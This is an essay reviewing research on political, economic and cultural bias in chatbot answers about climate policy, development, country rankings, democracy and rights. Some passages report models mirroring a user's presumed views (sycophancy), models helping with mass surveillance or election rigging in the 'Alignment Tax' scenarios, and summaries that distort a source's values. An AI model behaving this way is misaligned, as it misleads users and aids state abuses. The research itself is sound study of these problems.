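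The researchers read the answers for signs of bias, using a list they compiled from earlier studies, and counted how often particular words appeared. A reader can notice when an answer promises "systemic change" and then lists recycling schemes, which a word count would miss. But word counts are easier to repeat, because two readers may disagree about what is radical.

The chatbots tended to propose incremental solutions and to avoid any that would upset the economic, social or political order. Van der Ven was surprised by how often they recommended public awareness and education, which he considers ineffective. Summarizing the findings in UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, he adds that the chatbots avoided suggesting an end to colonialism or a rethink of endless economic growth. They almost never used the term "environmental justice". GPT-4 and Claude 2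 were no better than the older chatbots.

The answers relied mainly on quantitative work by scientists in industrialised countries, most of them men, and played down local and Indigenous knowledge. They often mentioned Indigenous peoples as victims of climate change and biodiversity loss, but paid little attention to Black people and women, even as victims. An answer about the village could likewise mention its fishers in every paragraph without ever suggesting that they know how to manage the lagoon.

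### Who gets the blame?

Van der Ven's team also counted which actors the chatbots named when asked who causes a problem, who is most responsible for it, and whether the chatbot could "name some names". The chatbots held governments most responsible, and assigned some blame to businesses but very little to investors and banks. Their answers about solutions also focused on governments and rarely proposed actions for businesses or investors.

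Counting how often answers name a group is a rough measure of blame, because "governments approved the trawlers" and "governments signed a treaty on trawlers" each add one to the governments' total, though only the first is an accusation. The near absence of investors is easier to interpret, because an answer that never mentions investors cannot contain an accusation against them. Global Witness's *Greenwashing and bothsidesism in AI chatbot answers* similarly found that chatbots failed to adequately reflect oil and gas companies' part in the climate crisis.

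A model can also avoid singling out any institution by assigning responsibility to all of them. In *Choosing a Model, Shaping a Future*, Bush, Aksoy and colleagues (2025) asked five models a hundred times each which institutions should ensure that AI progress fits with sustainable development. The models could choose any number of options from governments, technology companies, international research organisations, universities and campaign groups. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 chose all five every time. DeepSeek V3 chose each option in roughly half of its answers or fewer. Among 105 people who answered the same question, 77% chose governments and 66% chose technology companies.

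The models and the people differed more over trust. The answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek expressed the most confidence in governments and technology companies, the two institutions that the people trusted least. The question was about AI, not pollution, so it provides little evidence of whom models would blame for emptying a lagoon. Instructions to avoid negative sentences and words such as "cannot" and "however" may also have affected the models' answers.

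The wording of an ordinary question strongly affects the answer. In May 2026 a researcher in Malta put eight questions about overbuilding on the islands to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, three times each, with web search off. When the question was about ecological consequences, 92% of the statements in the answers described ecological damage. Answers about why overbuilding persists cited property speculation, weak regulation and an economy that depends on construction. Developers appeared in 49 of the 96 answers, so these newer chatbots did name businesses.

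Scientists and other experts appeared in only 12 of the 96 answers, and European Union institutions were missing from 52 of the 72 answers in which the researcher expected them. One person did all the coding and decided which actors each answer ought to mention, so another coder could get different counts. The change in answers between the two questions is more convincing, though it is partly to be expected because one question asks about causes. If the village asks what overfishing does to a reef, the answer will probably be about fish, and the village may have to ask why the lagoon is in trouble to get an answer that mentions the hotels.

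### German, Hindi and Spanish answers

The language of the question can also change what the answer emphasizes. In *Climate Change Rooted in Language*, Provost, Cardenas and Dash (2025) asked GPT-4o in three languages about the causes of climate change and its solutions. The German answers were concise and put technology and economics ahead of social concerns. The Hindi answers focused more on regional problems such as air pollution and water quality, and gave fewer figures. The Spanish answers were generally less detailed and stressed personal awareness.

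The comparison by Provost and colleagues shows that GPT-4o's answers differ between languages, but it doesn't establish their conclusion that the model amplifies the narratives of each language. That would require showing that its German answers focus more on technology than German writing about the climate does. Some of the difference may be useful, since air quality is an urgent matter for many Hindi speakers, but giving Spanish speakers less detail is harder to defend.

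*Silenced by design* (2026), a study in *Discourse & Society*, reports that models often reproduce Global North perspectives on the climate crisis and marginalise voices that stress justice. It also links this pattern to climate misinformation, but that link needs its own evidence because an answer can leave out a perspective without saying anything false.

A broader review by Schäfer, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Climate Change Communication in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found the same gap in other kinds of text. In one study it covers, climate stories written by a model tended to follow a single plot of hope and redemption, and neglected climate justice and people's vulnerability to climate change. But most of the research in the review is in English. The studies also use different models, prompts and settings, and often don't report them fully, so their agreement on justice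 is more reliable than any of their percentages.

### Greener than the German public

Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026), in *Greener Than Humans?*, found that models express fairly strong pro-environmental views, so lukewarm views probably don't explain why the remedies models propose are cautious. The researchers gave 31 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1, questions from a survey of environmental attitudes that Germany has run every two years since 1996. The 2024 survey had 2,552 participants.

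Seven of the questions measure feelings, such as whether the respondent is angry that Germany is missing its climate targets. Another ten measure what the survey calls cognition, meaning how people think about environmental issues rather than how many facts they know. An example is whether more environmental protection also means better health and quality of life for everyone. Each set gives a score from 0 to 10.

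Nineteen of the 31 models scored above the German average on both scales, and four scored below it on both. The models were closer to the survey's greener respondent types than to the groups that oppose environmental policy. Kunkel and colleagues found no clear link between a model's scores and its size or country of origin, although both versions of Grok were among the six lowest-scoring models.

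The models lean green, but only moderately. Twenty-two of them were within one standard deviation of the German average, a range that covers about two-thirds of the population. The baseline is also a single rich country, and a model that seems greener than the average German might not seem greener than the average Chilean. The researchers excluded eight models, five because they failed simple factual questions and three because their answers changed with the order of the options. The scores are steadier than the survey answers that Khan and colleagues examined, partly because the unsteady models were excluded.

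Three Claude models and GPT-4.1 scored very high on cognition but rather low on feelings. This may be because developers train some models to deny having emotions. Such a model might reject the statement "it makes me angry" but still agree with an angry environmentalist's beliefs.

### The price of a tonne of carbon dioxide

Kunkel and colleagues also asked the models what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs society and what emitting it *should* cost. Most answers fell between 50 and 200 euros. The German Environment Agency, where two of the researchers work, puts the damage at 300 euros. Eleven models gave figures of up to about 100 euros, near the market price. Companies in the European Union's emissions trading system paid an average of 73.43 euros a tonne at auction in 2025.

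A low figure does not have to mean a weak commitment to the climate. Much of the damage from a tonne emitted today lies decades ahead, so the total depends on how much future harm counts. The agency's estimate reduces its weight by 1% a year, at which rate 100 euros of damage in 50 years counts as about 61 euros now:

100 / 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 61

At 3% a year, it would count as 23 euros. A model could therefore use all the agency's climate science and still produce a lower price. It could also have learned the market price because news reports quote it so often, though nobody has tested this.

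When asked what emitting a tonne should cost, most models gave a price no higher than their own estimate of the damage it does, and often lower. The usual rule in economics textbooks is to set the price equal to the damage, so by that rule many of these prices were too low even on the models' own estimates. Kunkel and colleagues suggest that the word "should" brings in other considerations, such as the burden on society. They also warn against reading too much into the prices, because asking about billions instead of trillions of euros for protecting ecosystems could change a model's answer by orders of magnitude.

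A 300-euro carbon price is also hard to classify as incremental or radical. Carbon pricing is an ordinary market instrument that governments already use, and a price of 300 euros would leave ownership and political institutions as they are, but it would be about four times what European companies pay now. A researcher sorting answers into these categories would have to decide whether the kind of change or its size matters more.

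### What happens when users say who they are

Kunkel and colleagues repeated the attitude questions with three models, adding a role. They either assigned the role to the model ("You are a CFO") or had the user claim it ("I am a CFO"). They plotted each model's two scores as a point and measured how far the point moved from its usual position. The table gives the average distance over six professional roles.

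| Model | Role assigned to the model | Role claimed by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 2.03 | 1.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.68 | 1.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.28 | 0.74 |

These shifts are large, since the usual scores of all 31 models lie between 6 and 10. The environmental campaigner role raised both scores in all three models, and the economic liberal role tended to lower both. The finance chief and start-up employee roles produced answers closer to the default, though often somewhat less green.

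A user who assigns a model a role wants it to answer in that role. The last column is more worrying, because a user who mentions a job has not asked for different opinions, yet Claude's answers shifted more in this case than when it was told to play the part. Researchers call the tendency to mirror a user's presumed beliefs sycophancy. The mirroring was also inaccurate. When the user claimed to belong to one of the five attitude groups in the German survey, the models' scores missed that group's real position by about two points on average.

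A hotel manager and a fisher on the same lagoon might therefore get different advice, reflecting some of the views each is presumed to hold. This extrapolates from survey scores, since Kunkel and colleagues did not ask the models for a plan.

### Agreeing with an idea and proposing it

Several of the ten cognition questions cover ideas familiar from van der Ven's work. Respondents say whether the industrialised world long ago reached natural limits to growth, whether people should accept a lower standard of living for the sake of the environment, and whether societies must find ways to live well independently of economic growth. A model with a very high score has probably agreed with ideas that the chatbots of 2023 rarely raised on their own.

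Part of the explanation may be that the models are newer. Earth Hero's informal check, *Are AI Chatbots Biased on Climate?*, gives some reason to doubt this, because the chatbots it tested still gave much the same list of renewable energy, efficiency, electric transport and carbon capture. But this check was far less thorough than van der Ven's study.

A more likely explanation is that the two tasks are different. A survey presents the idea of living well without growth and the model only has to agree, but an open question requires the model to come up with that idea ahead of dozens of more common ones. The model can also agree with a survey statement without giving anything up, whereas a plan has to leave some things out to make room for others.

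Bush and colleagues offer a small demonstration. Their questionnaire measured how far models see AI and sustainability as compatible, on a scale from 1 to 6. Llama 3.3 was the most enthusiastic, at 5.52, and GPT-4o the most sceptical, at 2.86. The researchers then had each model divide a company's budget of one million between a greener supply chain and the use of AI in advertising. Llama gave AI the least of any model, 272,500 on average, while the sceptical GPT-4o gave it 399,500. Anyone who had predicted the budgets from the attitudes would have got these two the wrong way round. (In fairness, a model can believe that AI helps the environment and still see little point in AI adverts.)

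Separating a model's attitude from its framing would take three tasks. Researchers could first ask whether the model agrees that societies must learn to live well without growth. They could then ask it a hundred times, without hints, how Germany should cut its emissions, and count the proposals that don't depend on growth. Finally, they could have it rank a list of ways to cut those emissions, from heat pumps to a cap on the total use of raw materials. If the model agrees with the statement and ranks the cap highly but never mentions one unprompted, its framing is the problem. If it agrees but ranks the cap last, the agreement was shallow. People should do all three tasks too, for comparison, because plenty of Germans who agree that growth has limits might also answer "more wind turbines" when asked what to do.

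### Carbon markets, growth and land rights

In *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT*, Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin (2024) used a questionnaire to have ChatGPT rate six kinds of policy. Almost 800 researchers who had published on climate policy had already completed the same questionnaire, and the study compared their answers with ChatGPT's. One of the policies, cap-and-trade, works like the tradable catch shares in the village. The government limits total emissions, and companies buy and sell permits within the limit. The table shows some of ChatGPT's ratings.

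| Policy | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Importance, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct regulation | High | Moderate | 4 |
| Carbon tax | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | 4 |
| Support for innovation | Moderate | High | 4 |
| Cap-and-trade | High | Moderate | 3 |
| Subsidies for adopting clean technology | Moderate | High | 3 |
| Information, such as education or ecolabels | Low to moderate | High | 2 |

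Education comes last when ChatGPT rates remedies, even though chatbots kept proposing it to van der Ven. The two teams, however, used different prompts and possibly different versions of ChatGPT. The ratings also suggest that chatbots propose education so often because a cheap, uncontroversial idea is easy to add to any list, as ChatGPT rated it "high" on cost, fairness and feasibility.

ChatGPT's answers matched the majority view of the researchers on eight of ten statements about carbon pricing, which includes both taxes and cap-and-trade. The weaknesses it mentioned were mostly practical difficulties with setting the price correctly, protecting poorer households, winning public support and preventing companies from moving their emissions abroad. Its answers did not cover whether a company should be able to own a right to pollute, or what happens to people living on land that someone else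 uses to earn carbon credits. This may be because the question was only about how carbon pricing compares with other policies.

The questionnaire also had three statements about economic growth. Supporters of green growth expect an economy to keep expanding while its environmental damage falls to a safe level. ESCP Business School's *Shades of green growth scepticism among climate policy researchers* defines the two main alternatives. Degrowth is a deliberate and fair reduction in consumption and economic activity in rich countries. Under agrowth, governments stop treating GDP as a measure of progress and accept whatever growth their other policies produce.

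Both belong to a wider school called post-growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the school's three main reasons for criticising the pursuit of GDP: economic activity is tightly tied to energy and material use, extra income does little for people's wellbeing once they have met their needs, and growth in wealthy countries has been slowing anyway.

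ChatGPT declined to agree or disagree with the three statements and instead gave what it called the "prevailing view" on each, followed by other opinions. Salekpay and colleagues interpret its answer on growth and life satisfaction as support for green growth, its answer on rich countries giving up growth as support for degrowth, and its answer on paying for environmental protection as close to agrowth. These labels are debatable, since the first and third answers are labelled differently but both begin with the prevailing view that growth is beneficial and then give critics' objections.

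Models can respond quite favorably when a user asks by name about an alternative to economic growth. *Even AI Understands Limits to Growth*, published by CASSE, a group that campaigns for an economy of constant size, judged that ChatGPT could do the group's marketing, though the chatbot had not made clear that growth in such an economy would be zero. This is a single anecdote, but it is consistent with models leaving out alternatives that they can describe when asked.

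None of the six policies in the questionnaire covers land ownership, and nobody seems to have run a comparable test on land rights. Researchers could ask a model how to slow deforestation in a particular region, then count how often it proposes legally recognizing a community's territory. They would also need to check whether the answer describes the community as an owner or as a group that someone else should consult.

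### Feasibility and expert opinion

A defender of the chatbots could argue that cautious advice is often good advice. An official who must reduce smog before next winter needs measures the city can pass, and a call to dismantle colonialism will not help. Governments have also tried carbon taxes and subsidies many times, so there is evidence on how they work, while nobody has run a rich country on degrowth principles for a decade and measured the result.

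This defence is strongest when the user has a limited budget and a deadline. It is weaker when the user asks a general question about how to stop climate change, because feasible measures may fall far short of that goal. Earth Hero objects that the chatbots' lists did not address how to cut emissions by nearly half by 2030. A cautious answer could meet that objection by estimating how much its measures would achieve. Kunkel and colleagues add that models learn from past text and, at their usual settings, are less likely to suggest anything absent from it. The measures that models present as feasible may therefore be those that governments have already used.

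The researchers who took the climate questionnaire rated effectiveness as by far the most important criterion for judging a policy, ahead of feasibility. ChatGPT gave effectiveness, efficiency, fairness and feasibility the maximum score. Only 52 of the researchers (6.5%) did the same. When asked again in a different way, ChatGPT listed several important criteria but left out effectiveness.

Expert opinion does not consistently support either the chatbots or their critics. It supports the chatbots on education. The researchers rated the importance of information policies at 3.7 out of 5, well above ChatGPT's 2, although van der Ven considers the evidence against awareness campaigns overwhelming. Salekpay and colleagues agreed with ChatGPT rather than the researchers on some points, such as the effectiveness of cap-and-trade.

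On growth, most of the same researchers support the critics. In the survey, 27% favoured green growth, 28% degrowth and 45% agrowth. *Idea of green growth losing traction among climate policy researchers*, the survey team's article in The Conversation, reports widespread scepticism about green growth in high-income countries. A model that leaves out degrowth and agrowth is therefore not following specialist opinion.

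But support for green growth was stronger among economists and researchers from developing countries, while researchers in the richer countries of the OECD were more critical of it. Van der Ven treats models' silence about growth and colonialism as parts of the same bias. On this evidence, a model that gave degrowth more attention would move closer to the views of researchers in rich countries and further from those of many researchers in poorer ones.

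## Whose ideas shape answers about development and government?

The dispute over growth is part of an older argument about why some countries are rich and others poor. African and Caribbean scholars have contributed a great deal to that argument. Between September 2025 and February 2026, McKenna and Tshuma tested whether these scholars' ideas appear in chatbots' answers about development (*Insidious by Design*, 2026).

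The two South African researchers put four questions to each of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, which gave them 16 answers. They asked how the "developed world" differs from the "underdeveloped world", how African countries can achieve development, what developing countries need, and how aid organisations should work in Africa.

### What sixteen answers had in common

All four chatbots began their first answer with a caveat about the terms, then compared countries by the usual measures, such as GDP, life expectancy and literacy. ChatGPT called "underdeveloped" problematic but continued to use it. Copilot made a table contrasting strong, industrialised economies with weak, agricultural ones.

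When asked what developing countries need, the chatbots gave a checklist of good governance, infrastructure, education, technology and a more varied economy. On aid, they recommended local ownership, training, and accountability to the people who receive it. None of their answers addressed whether aid can bring about development at all. The main reason they gave for including women was that it would make projects work better.

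McKenna and Tshuma list the thinkers the answers left out, including Walter Rodney, a Guyanese historian who taught in Tanzania. In *How Europe Underdeveloped Africa* (1972), Rodney argued that Europe had produced Africa's poverty. In his account, the slave trade removed workers, and colonial economies exported raw materials that built up industry elsewhere. Rodney used "underdeveloped" to describe something done to a place, while Copilot's table presents it as a stage that a place has not yet moved past.

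Samir Amin, an Egyptian-French economist, thought that poor countries could not catch up by trading more on the existing terms, because those terms undervalue their labour. His remedy was "delinking", in which a government keeps trading but sets its own priorities first and fits foreign trade around them.

Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, based his policy on *ujamaa*, Swahili for "familyhood", in which people would share land and work in self-reliant villages. In the 1970s his government moved millions of people into planned villages, many by force, and farming suffered.

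One answer from Claude did mention the Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, but it cited her book *Dead Aid* (2009) only to note that people disagree about aid. Moyo argues that aid has fed corruption and dependence in Africa, and that governments should raise money through bonds, trade and investment. McKenna and Tshuma describe her key argument as linking aid to colonisation, which makes her sound closer to Amin than she is. African thought on development includes several traditions, and drawing on Moyo would move an answer towards markets while drawing on Amin would move it away from them.

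Sixteen answers is a very small sample. Even if each had a 17% chance of mentioning Rodney, there would be about a one-in-20 chance that none did. The questions were also only one line long, and a short answer to a short question may name nobody. McKenna and Tshuma do not report how often the answers named Western theorists, so Rodney's absence may partly reflect a lack of references to theorists in general. They mostly used free versions, and they do not report checking whether two people reading separately would judge the answers alike. They call their findings suggestive, not definitive.

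Some of the omissions are also easy to defend. A model asked what developing countries need has good reason not to recommend resettling farmers. The researchers also count the African Union's long-term plan, Agenda 2063, among the missing African ideas. But that plan calls for growth, industry and infrastructure, so the checklist isn't foreign to African governments.

The absence of Rodney's central claim is harder to excuse, because the claim answers the first question. The chatbots mentioned colonialism briefly and then described poor countries by what they lack. They could very probably have included the claim, since Rodney's book is famous and, as McKenna and Tshuma note, models can write about African thinkers when asked.

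Context about the user might bring some of it out. In another part of the study, ChatGPT wrote a story about a character called Sioux McKenna who lived in an apartment overlooking Central Park. When McKenna logged in as herself and asked again, the character became a South African researcher drinking rooibos tea. A logged-in student in Makhanda might also get a different answer about development, but nobody tested that.

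### Economic advice and the role of the state

Mainstream economists also disagree with one another, and larger studies have examined where models stand in those disagreements. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with a panel of elite economists who had voted on 885 propositions since 2011. The models usually agreed with the panel, but did worse where the economists were divided.

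*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at cases where people who favour government intervention and people who favour markets would expect different results. Of 10,490 findings from leading economics and finance journals, each stating whether one thing raised or lowered another, 1,056 were such cases. For example, people who favour markets would expect a higher minimum wage to reduce hiring because labour costs more, while people who favour intervention would expect jobs to hold up because workers have more to spend.

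Twenty models then predicted the result of each study from a description of its setting. For 878 of the disputed findings, the published result matched one side's expectation. On average, models were right 70.3% of the time when the evidence fitted the interventionist view and 59.8% when it fitted the market view. Seventeen of the 20 models showed this pattern, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 leaned slightly the other way. The accuracy gap was 20.2 points in healthcare and 1.0 in trade.

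Lee and colleagues treat the 10.5-point gap as ideological bias, and show that it remains when both sets of questions are equally difficult. But the published results favoured the interventionist side in 57.7% of cases, and the models predicted that side at nearly the same rate, 59.5%. A program that ignored every detail and gave the interventionist answer at that rate would be right on 59.5% of the questions where that answer was correct and 40.5% of the others, a gap of 19 points. So the smaller gap could come from models that have learned what journals usually report and rely on it when unsure. Their answers would still mislead a finance ministry whose case is unusual.

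*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) studied models' policy preferences, rather than their predictions, using a conjoint experiment. In this method, respondents judge invented policies whose effects vary, which reveals the effects that influence them most. Unemployment, inequality, financial stability and environmental harm influenced the models' judgments more than growth, inflation or government debt did. Inflation mattered more when the policy was monetary, and debt mattered more when the policy was about tax.

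This is compatible with McKenna and Tshuma's finding that chatbots repeated the World Bank's checklist, because the scale from market to state lies largely inside one tradition. A model's answers can favour public healthcare and a high minimum wage without ever addressing whether trade with rich countries keeps poor ones poor. The labels also mean different things in different places. When Iazdi (2023), in *Vieses Orto Heterodoxos e os Algoritmos Economistas do ChatGPT*, asked Brazilian academic economists whether ChatGPT's policy advice was orthodox or heterodox, they disagreed on what the two words meant.

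### Twenty million forced choices

Governments and investors also compare countries, and how a model portrays a country may affect its advice on these comparisons. *The silicon gaze* (2026), by Kerche, Zook and Graham, is the largest audit of such portrayals. Its title adapts the "male gaze", a term from film theory for how cinema shows women as men see them. The researchers argue that models likewise show places from the viewpoint of the people who built the models and wrote their training text.

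Between March and May 2025, researchers sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each had the form "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?", with an added instruction that made the model reply with one name. The questions compared places in 311 ways, on subjects from food and looks to business and politics. They covered 197 countries, along with states, cities or neighbourhoods in Brazil, Britain and the United States.

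Because the model sometimes preferred whichever name came first, the team asked about every pair in both orders. With 197 countries, that takes 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions per comparison. For each pair, a country gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose it neither time, and got nothing if the model chose it once. Scores could therefore range from −196 to 196.

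About 16% of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. These outcomes were most common for insulting questions about individuals, such as whose people are uglier or lazier, and rarest for questions about safety, work–life balance, economic corruption and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that preference tuning trained the model to avoid insulting people but not to avoid judging societies. If so, tuning has left the model most likely to rank places on questions that concern government.

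ChatGPT ranked richer, mostly Western regions more favourably on questions ranging from beauty to safety, according to the university's press release, *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (Kerche and Graham, 2026). On safety, however, a ranking that favours rich countries may be partly right, since murder is much rarer in Western Europe than in much of Latin America. Finding a skew would require comparing the ranking with crime figures to see, for instance, whether the United States places above poorer countries that have fewer murders. The team left such comparisons for later work and warns against reading any of the rankings as simply correct or incorrect.

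They sort what they found into five overlapping types of bias.

| Type | How it works | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | The model has far more text, mostly in English, about some places than others | France comes first for "artsy" people, while China is only in the middle |
| Pattern | The model repeats word pairings that are common in its text, whatever the evidence | Every high-income country is in the top group for "smarter", and Chad is last |
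| Averaging | The model blends its sources into one simple story, or relies on a single thread where sources are few | Iran comes first for poetry, and Western Sahara last for musicians |
| Trope | The model repeats stereotypes too mild for safety training to remove | Costa Rica has the best "vibes", and North Korea is the stingiest |
| Proxy | The model replaces a vague quality with something countable | The United States and Israel score highly for "entrepreneurial spirit", perhaps because they have many start-ups |

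Corruption looks like an example of proxy bias, though the audit does not establish this. Transparency International publishes a well-known yearly ranking based on how corrupt experts and businesspeople perceive each country's public sector to be. A model that repeated the ranking would present their impressions as a fact about governments.

The typology is useful as a list of suspicions, but less so as an explanation. The researchers could not inspect the training text or the model's probabilities, so they inferred each cause from the maps. Scarce text explains why the Marshall Islands rank low for art or bread, and it also explains why Iran ranks high for poetry. An account that fits both outcomes needs some further test to tell when each will happen. (Plenty of critics would also put Persian poetry first.)

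### How much do forced choices reveal?

An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the method in a statement quoted in Axios' *What ChatGPT secretly thinks about San Diego*, saying that forced choices and older models don't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT or how current models behave.

The first part of the objection has some merit. The team used a temperature of 0.1, so a model that favours Germany 60% to 40% will name Germany about 98% of the time. A weak preference therefore scores nearly the same as a strong one. For the same reason, the 97% agreement between answers to repeated questions is little evidence of how strong the preferences are. The choices also did not always form a consistent order, since the model could prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A.

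Different forced choices can give opposite results. Nigeria was among the more favoured countries in Mazeika and colleagues' test of how GPT-4o values lives. The model weighted Nigerian lives at roughly 20 times American ones, according to a summary in *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*. Khan and colleagues found that such preferences can disappear when the model has a neutral option.

Still, the lean can also appear in answers to ordinary questions. When the team asked ChatGPT's public website for the best country in the world, it gave a long, diplomatic answer with several criteria, but every country it listed was rich and most were Western. This was only one conversation. OpenAI may be right about current models, since nobody appears to have repeated the whole audit on one. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* does put forced choices to newer models, including Claude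 Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The models give a brief reason and then choose which of two countries they would rather see gain influence, which makes it easier to see what a choice is based on.

### When GPT-3 summarised other countries' policies

Officials often ask models to summarise documents, a more common request than ranking countries. Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, tested whether a summary keeps the values of the original. In 2021 they used an early GPT-3 with little of the later training that makes a model follow instructions. Team members chose texts from countries they knew and asked the model for either a short summary or one that a seven-year-old could follow.

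One text came from an Australian firearms law, which calls gun ownership a privilege that depends on public safety. Four of six summaries kept that principle reasonably well. One blamed the Greens party. Another warned that the government would eventually confiscate all firearms and end the right to self-defence, and urged readers to contact their representatives. It also mentioned a ban on semi-automatic rifles, which was not in the passage, so the model had evidently drawn both facts and political views from other writing about gun laws.

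Summaries of a passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* that mocks men's fantasies of conquest were less faithful. Only three of nine kept the critique, and one turned it into advice that women find "nice guys" boring. In 2015, the German chancellor Angela Merkel defended the admission of refugees as a constitutional duty. The team judged six of 20 summaries of her speech faithful, ten altered and five nonsensical, although these counts add up to 21. One altered summary called for limits on immigration.

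Texts from the United Nations and its cultural agency, UNESCO, kept their values better. Johnson and colleagues suggest that wording negotiated to suit many governments resists this kind of drift. Another possible explanation is that the model had learned the UN declarations well, because they appear all over the web in identical words. Their values may also have been close to the model's already, since, as the researchers mention, critics accuse the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of favouring Western liberalism. Testing the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights would help separate these explanations, because many governments negotiated it but it also gives individuals duties to family and community.

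The team chose its examples to illustrate possible outputs and makes no claim about how common they were. A model trained only to continue text may also follow a request for a summary with an angry online comment. Today's models handle such requests far better, so the gun-law summary is weak evidence about them. It does show where the skew came from before developers added most of their further training.

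### Democracy and rights in American and Chinese models

Newer studies often compare American models with Chinese ones. *Echoes of Power* (2025) includes the question "Is China a democracy?" ChatGPT's answer was no, because one party has governed since 1949. DeepSeek's answer used the Chinese government's own phrase, "whole-process people's democracy", and added that the system does not meet Western liberal standards.

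DeepSeek's answer contains two ideas of democracy and ChatGPT's only one, but DeepSeek's second idea is the official view of a government that allows no rival party to compete for power. The answer gives no sign that Chinese citizens might dispute this view, so it adds the state's position without adding the views of the people it governs.

The language of the question may matter as much as the maker of the model. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) asked models from several countries about tensions between the United States and China. All 11 gave answers more favourable to China in Mandarin than in English. The researchers also tried Portuguese, to check whether any foreign language would have this effect. The shift was about a seventh as large and appeared in only eight models. This suggests that the cause is something about Chinese text in particular, but the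 researchers did not alter any training data, so they cannot prove it.

*Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with OpenAI's o3-mini-high and found that a model's origin still made some difference. In Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 added pro-state content unprompted, while o3-mini-high mostly did so when the question invited it. The rates were low, at about 2% of answers in Traditional Chinese for both models.

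*Made-in China, Thinking in America* showed that Chinese and American models can give nearly the same survey answers on more personal values. A Chinese model can therefore repeat the Chinese government's account of democracy and still answer questions about family or authority much as Americans do.

Human rights are a baseline that most governments have at least endorsed. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* tested 11 models on 1,152 invented scenarios in which an action would restrict a right. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as the rights to housing and education, more readily than limits on civil and political rights, such as free speech. They also accepted more limits in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Romanian.

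That order of priority is a political position. The United States has never ratified the main treaty on economic and social rights, while many poorer countries have long insisted that the two groups of rights are equal. But the models' answers may also reflect the law, because the same treaty lets states fulfil economic rights gradually, as their resources allow. Separating the political explanation from the legal one would require scenarios in which the government clearly has the money.

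When models argue against a right, they seldom reject it openly. In *UDHRBench* (2026), experts assessed 4,496 answers from ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and the Qatari model Fanar against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Answers that breached it typically appealed to efficiency, risk management or scientific neutrality. An adviser could justify removing fishers from a lagoon in the same terms, and the advice would read like ordinary administration.

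Some tests look at what models will do for a state instead of what they say about it. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* describes 103 scenarios in which someone asks for help with tasks such as mass surveillance or rigging an election. Claude Fable 5 resisted in 91.3% of them, DeepSeek V3.2 in 1% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in none. Claude Fable 5 and Llama 4 Maverick both come from American companies, so the developer's nationality explains little here. Claude Fable 5 is also much newer than Llama 4, and its developer may have trained it more heavily to refuse.

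### Customary law

All of these tests concern the modern state and the rights people hold against it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that this model of law, with its courts, contracts and legislation, developed in Western Europe and reached most of the world through colonisation, codification and trade. Customary and Indigenous systems keep order differently, often through community members rather than an independent authority.

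Tests of models' legal skill mostly leave out law that doesn't come from a state. According to *TW-LegalBench* (2026), existing tests concentrate on English-speaking countries whose courts build on precedent. That benchmark adds Taiwan's code-based law, but this is still state law. *Position* (2026) gives the example of a user asking "Is this contract enforceable?" without naming a country. The model has to assume some legal system, and many tests default to American law. Mor-Lan and colleagues found the same default when they asked models about constitutions and emergency numbers.

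*AfriNORM* (Gali, Belay and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing models on customary law. It uses multiple-choice scenarios about African norms and taboos, the strict rules on what a person must or must not do in a given situation. Models scored well in English and much worse in Yorùbá, a major language of Nigeria. Gali and colleagues attribute the drop more to confusion about what the Yorùbá text implies for the norm than to a bias towards rules from elsewhere.

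The English scores are encouraging, but the questions were multiple-choice, and a taboo is only part of a legal system. Customary law also determines who may make a rule, who judges a breach and what happens when the state disagrees. Nobody seems to have tested models on those questions. Advice to the coastal village would have to address them to be useful, because a recent rāhui rests on both customary and state authority. A good answer would have to explain who in the community can close the lagoon and which government regulation lets them keep an outsider's boat out.

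## Do such answers change what people think and which futures they imagine?

Suppose an official reads a chatbot's answer about the village's lagoon and then writes a plan with no rāhui in it. The official might have chosen quotas anyway, so the answer may have made no difference. To show that such answers do make a difference, researchers would need evidence for four claims: that people use models for questions like this, that the answers shift their opinions, that the answers narrow the ideas they come up with, and that narrower ideas lead to different policies. Experiments support the claim about opinions well, but the other three are harder to establish.

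### Who asks, and who reads the result

Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and politics is one of the subjects they discuss, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that a similar number of people draft and refine text with AI, and describes such writing as already pervasive in politics, law and academia.

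These totals are weak evidence of how much policy starts from a model's answer, because an official who has a chatbot tidy up a letter counts the same as one who asks it how to manage a lagoon. Pink (2025), in *Response to the LLM discussion on Investigating Possible Futures*, mentions growing interest among international organisations and businesses in using AI for faster foresight, the systematic study of possible futures, but that interest doesn't show how many of them use it.

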